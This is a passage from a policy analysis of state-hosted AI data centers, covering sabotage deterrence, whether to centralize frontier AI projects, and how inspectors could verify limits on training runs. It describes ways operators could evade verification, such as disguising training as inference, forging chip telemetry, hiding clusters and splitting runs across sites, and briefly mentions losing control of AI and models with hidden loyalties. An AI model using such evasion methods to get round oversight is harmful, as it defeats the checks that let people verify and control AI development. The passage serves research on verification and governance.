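The vulnerability of data centers might also help keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider a country that tries to dominate the world with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly every mental task. They argue that this country would threaten its rivals whether it succeeded or lost control of the AI, so the rivals would sabotage the project first. If every country expects this, none will try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

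Sabotage could begin quietly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an escalation ladder from cyberattacks and model poisoning to the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains. To keep the situation stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that countries make their escalation ladders clear, give rivals some visibility into their data centers, and build them far from cities. Dugway, in the Utah desert, fits that last recommendation, but Fort Bliss borders El Paso, a city of almost 700,000 people.

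Strong security could make this kind of deterrence more dangerous. An air gap, vetted staff and inspected hardware would block most of the quieter forms of sabotage, so a frightened rival might see missiles as its only option. It would also know less about what the site was doing, and might assume the worst.

RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. An important difference is that a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but it has to sabotage an AI project before the developer finishes the model and copies it elsewhere. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that countries can judge a rival's progress well enough to do this. They can count buildings and chips, but a better training method may be invisible from outside,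 so they could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

The strikes of 2026 support the claim that data centers are easy to damage, but not the claim that fear of attack restrains anyone. Russia and Ukraine repeatedly hit each other's data centers, but they were already at war, and neither is known to have been trying to stop a dangerous AI project. The theory's central prediction therefore remains untested.

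### When one failure stops everything

Cloud companies expect buildings to fail, so they divide each region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centers that can take over from one another. This didn't keep Amazon's Bahrain region running, because Iranian strikes damaged several zones at once. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the region was still effectively offline in September 2026, and that Amazon said it couldn't recover data stored only in one of its three zones in the Emirates.

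Yandex had a similar problem. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* that the company moved work to its other data centers after the first strike. The next strikes hit two of those centers.

If each site has a 5% chance per year of a fault that shuts it down for months, a country that puts all its frontier computing in one site has a 5% chance each year of losing all of it. With five separate sites, it would have a 23% chance of losing at least one, but almost no chance of losing all five. Separate sites give this protection only if they don't share a weak point, such as a gas pipeline, a chip design or a piece of software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world.

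Vetting could also become a shared weak point. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had stolen background-check records on more than 21 million people from its personnel office. If one agency vetted the staff of every AI developer, a foreign intelligence service could use a similar theft to learn which researchers had relatives abroad or debts, even if the developers were on separate land.

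Officials might also have to close every secured site at once if the sites shared one design and inspectors found a serious flaw in it. The sites would stay closed until someone fixed the flaw. Such caution can be expensive even at a single laboratory, as when Los Alamos shut down over two disks that never existed. Using different designs would reduce this risk but give inspectors more to learn, so some sites would probably end up less secure.

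### Who gets shut out by secrecy?

Building on government land can make a project easier for the public to follow. Much of the public information about Portsmouth comes from environmental notices and permit records that a company might not have had to provide on private land. Classification makes a project harder to follow, whoever owns the land.

Courts often defer to officials who say evidence is secret. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilian engineers who died in an Air Force crash asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court let the government withhold it without showing it to a judge. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and revealed little about the secret equipment on board. An AI company that lost its place at a classified site could face the same problem if the reasons were in a document it wasn't allowed to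 read.

Legislators may get information they can't use. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the few members of Congress briefed on a secret wiretapping program, wrote to the vice president that he couldn't evaluate it because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and wasn't allowed to consult his staff. A senator trying to judge a report on a model's hidden loyalties would need even more expert help.

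Outside researchers and rival companies would also lose the chance to find mistakes. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of each other's models and published the results. They couldn't easily do this with a classified model. And a company might never learn that officials had given its competitor better access to chips or vetting.

Private developers also keep their methods secret, and they don't have to answer freedom of information requests, whereas congressional committees can demand classified documents from the government. A secured site is meant to keep some things secret, but a government could protect the weights and methods while still publishing who may use the model, roughly what it can do, and who has independently tested it. It could also give congressional committees their own cleared AI specialists, since that kind of help would have been more useful to Rockefeller than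 another briefing.

### One project or several?

These dangers might still be worth accepting if one well-guarded project were much safer than several weaker ones. A single project would pool resources, end the race between American developers, and probably get the government's best security. Each extra project also adds another chance for someone to lose control of a dangerous model.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, accepts that a single project would probably reduce racing between Western companies, though regulation could also reduce it and competition sometimes encourages companies to make their models safer. The effect on China is less clear. A combined project might gain a longer lead, which would let it slow down at a critical moment, but China might respond by combining its own projects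 and trying harder to steal the American model.

The security argument for concentration depends partly on whether attackers must divide their effort among targets. Suppose that one project has a 5% chance each year of having its model weights stolen. If a spy agency could attack five equally protected projects just as hard, the chance of at least one theft would be 23%. If it had to divide a fixed number of skilled people among the five, the risk at each might fall to about 1%, and the chance of at least one theft would again be about 5%. AI agents that can break into networks make it more realistic than it was in 2024 that an agency could attack all five at full strength.

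Even so, the government could require or provide strong protection for each of several projects, so it doesn't have to combine them to make them secure. Forethought also points out that one very large project could have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones combined.

Forethought tentatively concludes that centralizing AI development in a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Without a rival project, fewer outsiders would have the skill and incentive to expose hidden loyalties or other abuse. The government could write checks and balances into a single project, but it could later remove them more easily than it could remove a competitor. Forethought calls the question very uncertain and says its conclusion could be wrong if only one project could be made secure enough.

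The most important thing to find out is probably whether the government could secure three or four SL5 sites. Nobody knows, because no developer has yet built a complete one. The Pentagon's switch away from Anthropic's models is some practical evidence for having several projects, since it depended on other companies having comparable models.

Some arrangements fall in between. Forethought suggests a central project that does only the initial training and safety testing, then shares models nearly as good as its best with many companies, which adapt and sell them. Or several developers could stay independent but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The second arrangement fits current US plans better, because the land and machines are already spread among several owners. It would still create a powerful new authority, so the officials who approve training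 should not also guard the sites or get first use of the models.

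## Could state-hosted compute support oversight of training and treaty verification?

A central body can't approve or refuse training runs unless it can find out what companies run on their chips. A government's inspectors start with an advantage if the chips are in a building it guards. A treaty also needs what researchers call verification, which is evidence of compliance that a rival government would trust. Guarding the building may make that evidence harder to get.

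### How quickly could someone break a limit?

Most proposed limits on AI training are based on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would ban training above a fixed number of operations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The lowest limit is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

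Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about what Nvidia's H100 can do, and that training uses 40% of this capacity. The chips would then do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second in total and reach 10²⁶ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Inspectors who came every three months could easily arrive after the run had finished. To be sure of catching it before the halfway point, they would have to inspect at least every two weeks.

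The table shows how this changes with the limit and the number of chips. The last row uses Epoch AI's projection for Colossus 2 in 2026.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1.4 million | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 2 days |

For the biggest sites and the lower limits, occasional visits are clearly useless for stopping a run. The chips have to be monitored all the time or keep records that inspectors can read later.

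### Shavit's training records

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how such records could function, and many later proposals borrow from this one. (Chinchilla was a language model of 2022.)

During training, each chip holds a piece of the model's weights. Under Shavit's plan, built-in software would pause the chip at random moments, copy that piece to storage and keep a hash of the copy, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The company would also keep a transcript of the training run, with the data in order, the settings and regular checkpoints.

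Inspectors would later pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the fingerprints. For each fingerprint, the company would have to produce a transcript that leads to those weights. Rerunning a whole transcript would take as much computation as the original training, so the inspectors would repeat only a few segments. They would start from one checkpoint, process the recorded data and check whether the result was close to the next checkpoint. They would do this on a "trusted cluster", a small isolated group of chips that both sides accept, to keep the company's data and weights secret. Repeating 1% of the 29-day run over 29 days would take about 1,000 similar chips.

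Inspectors could find a very large training run by checking a small share of a company's chips. Shavit calculates that for a company with 100,000 chips and a limit of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, about 60 checks a year would give a 90% chance of catching a serious violation. Even if the company spread the forbidden part of the run over a year, it would need about 4,000 chips at full speed, so each random check would have roughly a 4% chance of finding one of them. Lower limits would require many more checks, about 7,600 a year at 10²⁴ operations.

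The plan depends on transcripts being hard to forge, and Shavit left that problem open. Researchers had already fooled earlier versions of the test. Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, so an honest rerun doesn't exactly match the original, which makes cheating harder to detect.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) largely solves the rounding problem for a small model by making every type of chip add numbers in the same order and follow the same rounding rules. Anyone can now repeat any step in the training of the 1.6-billion-parameter model, even on an ordinary computer, and get exactly the same result. But the researchers made this possible by publishing all the training data and regular checkpoints, which no frontier developer would do. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a more private method, in which a company seals its records and opens only the parts an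 auditor picks, though the auditor still sees the checkpoints and data for those parts.

### Oversight by the host government

A host government could avoid some of this difficulty. Its inspectors can have security clearances and read the company's records inside the site, so they may not need a trusted cluster. A site built to the draft SL5 standard would produce some of these records anyway, through its checks on code and outside data.

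Counting the chips would be fairly easy for a government that controls the site's entrance. Guards could record each delivery and compare the serial numbers with the company's register. A landlord with no guards at the entrance would have to rely on the register and occasional visits. Inspectors could check a random sample by serial number to confirm that the chips were still there and catch a company that had secretly sold some.

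The site's electricity meter shows roughly how busy the machines are. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 100,000 H100s would draw about 100 megawatts, so a reading of 100 megawatts would cast doubt on a company's report that half of them were idle. Traffic on the outgoing cables could show whether the chips were serving as many customers as the company said. Neither measurement would reliably distinguish training from other heavy computing work.

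Sensors on individual chips may be able to distinguish training from other work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 other programs. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen. Training stands out mainly because the chip's power use changes each time it pauses to update the weights.

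Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to disguise training as inference. Their software caught most of these attempts, though one kind often worked until they added a rule to detect it. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so the 29-day run would take between 40 and 94 days. Even an imperfect sensor could therefore give inspectors more time.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) describes a monitor that compares a GPU's supply current with recordings of permitted work and flags anything different, so it needs no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

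That is an excellent result for one chip running a small model, but at the same rate 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore alarms on isolated chips, since a frontier run uses thousands at once. This works only if false alarms are mostly independent from chip to chip, which a test on one chip can't establish.

Kimpson's monitor can also fail without warning if the operator trains a model while inspectors are recording the permitted work. State hosting would help here because the government could have sensors installed during construction and keep its own staff in the building during the recordings.

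An alarm would lead to a dispute before any penalty. Inspectors could ask for the records of the chips involved, rerun a segment of the training and hear the company's explanation. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, much as a financial auditor would. A court or an independent technical panel should judge the evidence, because the government is also the company's landlord.

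The government could do most of this on private land too. As Scher and colleagues note, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant without owning the plants. The published terms for federal data center sites don't require comparable monitoring. Even President Biden's lapsed condition on model evaluations would have required only tests of the models, not monitoring of how companies trained them.

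### What would a foreign government accept?

The US government might be satisfied with its own inspectors' report on a campus in Ohio, but China's government would have no reason to believe it. The US would likewise have no reason to believe a report by Chinese inspectors on a campus in China.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using six independent kinds of evidence. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that read network traffic, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Ideally, each could confirm compliance by itself, so a government would have to defeat all six to cheat without being caught. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could evade the technical methods until research has advanced much further.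 The methods that rely on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on gathering chips in monitored sites. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared site and list its chips, then update the list at least every 90 days. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and inspectors could watch the move. The sites wouldn't have to belong to governments, so either a state-hosted campus or a private data center such as Colossus 2 could qualify. Large private data centers could stay where they are, while owners of small clusters would move their chips into bigger buildings and use them remotely.

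In 90 days, 100,000 chips could finish three runs of 10²⁶ operations, so relying on the list alone would be far too slow. The draft also requires continuous checks at every declared site, which could include resident inspectors, cameras, power and network sensors, and reruns of declared work. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written approval before any training run above 10²² operations began. If inspectors still couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

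Each side would suspect a network monitor built by the other of spying or reporting false data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design to address this, building on the "digital perimeters" proposed in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). A device on the cables between the data center and the outside world would send inspectors a fingerprint of everything that passed. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light, would let the company see exactly what the inspectors received. Inspectors could later pick fingerprints at random, and the company would have to produce the matching data inside a secure checking facility. If the company had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false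 record. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but none has been built yet.

The draft sets short deadlines for disputes. A country accused of cheating would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Its accuser could also request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, which the accused country would have to allow within 24 hours of approval. That is fast for arms control, but 100,000 chips could do more than 3 × 10²⁴ operations in 24 hours, three times the draft's limit.

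Approval is the bigger weakness. An inspection would need a consensus of the treaty's executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as their model, handles this better because an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council's members vote to stop it. Even so, no country requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because such a public accusation is a serious step.

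### When the site itself is secret

The draft treaty lets sensitive sites give foreign inspectors less physical access in exchange for more automated monitoring. This is a reasonable concession for an intelligence agency's ordinary computers. But if governments moved frontier training into such sites, the chips most important to verify would get some of the weakest inspection.

The security measures would also block much of the evidence, because an accredited hall's shielding and power filters hide the electrical signals that inspectors would want to measure. The fear of spying is reasonable, since researchers have used similar measurements to recover details of a model's design and even its weights. A slower sensor might be an acceptable compromise. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their software worked almost as well with 256 times fewer measurements per second, and a slower recording should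 generally reveal less about the model, though it may still reveal something.

Monitoring the cables would help less at an SL5 site than at a commercial data center. The design by Cankaya and colleagues makes it hard to get the results of forbidden training out unnoticed, but it doesn't directly prevent the training. Researchers at an SL5 site could train a forbidden model and use it inside the building for months without sending much out.

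State-hosted sites would also have fewer whistleblowers. The draft treaty would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations, and it would offer whistleblowers asylum abroad. A government would find these protections hard to accept for staff with security clearances, who also know many secrets unrelated to the treaty.

### Borrowing from nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have a partial answer called managed access, which lets the inspected side hide secrets that don't matter to the inspection, as long as inspectors can still check what they came for. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, might apply to AI.

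At a secret data center, the host could cover screens and unrelated equipment, then let the foreign team choose servers at random. Shavit suggests removing sensitive parts such as storage drives and taking the chosen servers to a neutral site, so inspectors never enter the data center. There, the team could check the chips for tampering and read the fingerprints, while any reruns took place on the trusted cluster. The host would still worry about secrets left in the chips' memory, and the inspectors would worry about what the host had done to the servers on the way.

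Inspectors could use cameras and seals to monitor sites between visits. The IAEA has over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. A seal on a server cabinet or a switched-off power line would be a cheap way to show that chips had stayed idle.

A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles and let each side watch the gates of a former missile factory on the other's territory for 13 years. Inspectors weighed vehicles large enough to carry a missile and sometimes X-rayed them, but they couldn't go into the factory. A similar arrangement could show that no new chips had entered a data center. It couldn't show what the existing chips were doing, because a forbidden training run doesn't require moving anything physical through the gates.

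The nuclear comparison also has a political limit. The IAEA does most of its work at civilian sites in countries without nuclear weapons, and the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty don't have to open their weapons laboratories to it. A secret AI campus run for the US or Chinese government would be much more like a weapons laboratory than a civilian power station.

Choosing the location carefully would avoid part of the problem. A 1991 nuclear treaty kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites to make them easier to monitor, and Scher and colleagues similarly propose keeping AI chips apart from other computers. The same reasoning counts against the Army base at Fort Bliss and the nuclear weapons site at Savannah River, where foreign inspectors might see much more than a data center and the government would have good reason to keep them out. The private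 land at Portsmouth would be easier to open to inspectors.

### Hidden clusters and divided training runs

Inspecting declared sites doesn't reveal undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their large cooling equipment. This figure comes from one study, in which software that searched satellite images missed every data center in the sample below that size. A cluster of 1,000 chips needs only the kind of cooling equipment found at hospitals and supermarkets.

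These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. They also estimate that about a million AI chips may have no traceable owner. A secret cluster of 10,000 chips would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁶ operations, which gives intelligence agencies a fair chance of finding it, but it would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ in three days.

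Better training methods will make this worse. If they keep halving the computing needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, a model that now takes 29 days to train on 100,000 chips would need only about 12,500 chips to train in 29 days two years from now. That is close to the size that satellites start to miss. This is why the draft treaty would also restrict research on training methods. Such restrictions would be far more intrusive than counting chips and probably much harder to enforce.

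A country could also divide a run among many ordinary sites. A hundred buildings with 1,000 chips each could finish the 29-day run almost on schedule if the connections between them were good enough. Shavit points out that an audit of one owner would probably miss a run if several owners each contributed a few chips. Inspectors could treat all the world's owners as one, but then they would need many more checks. Shavit estimated that catching runs of about 10²⁵ operations this way would take roughly 230 inspectors, fewer than the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate assumed ten million chips worldwide, and there are now at least twice as many.

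Splitting a training run across sites would do much less to hide it if inspectors could tell training from other work at each site. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a test for this, based on readings that chips already produce. The test would be cheap to use in thousands of buildings. But the operator's own software supplies the readings, and Gargiulo and Kulp warn that the software could forge them.

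### When the host is also the suspect

Forged evidence is a particular worry at a state-hosted site, because the government that might be cheating controls the guards, the electricity meter and the register of chips. It could order a company to run forbidden training and keep it secret. A private owner could lie too, but its government would have some reason to catch it.

Foreign inspectors would therefore want evidence that the host doesn't control, including data from their own sensors and from servers they choose. Factory records would also help. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and three companies make the special memory those chips need. If a country's register listed far fewer chips than the factories had shipped there, other governments would have reason to ask questions. China's growing chip industry would be harder to check this way.

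Government land might be more useful for the trusted cluster than for the training site. Baker and colleagues list such clusters among the things that still need to be built, and both sides would have to be able to guard them. A cluster of about 1,000 chips would fit in a single small building. Two governments could design the building together, inspect every part and guard it jointly, which is hard to imagine at a ten-gigawatt campus that holds one country's secrets.
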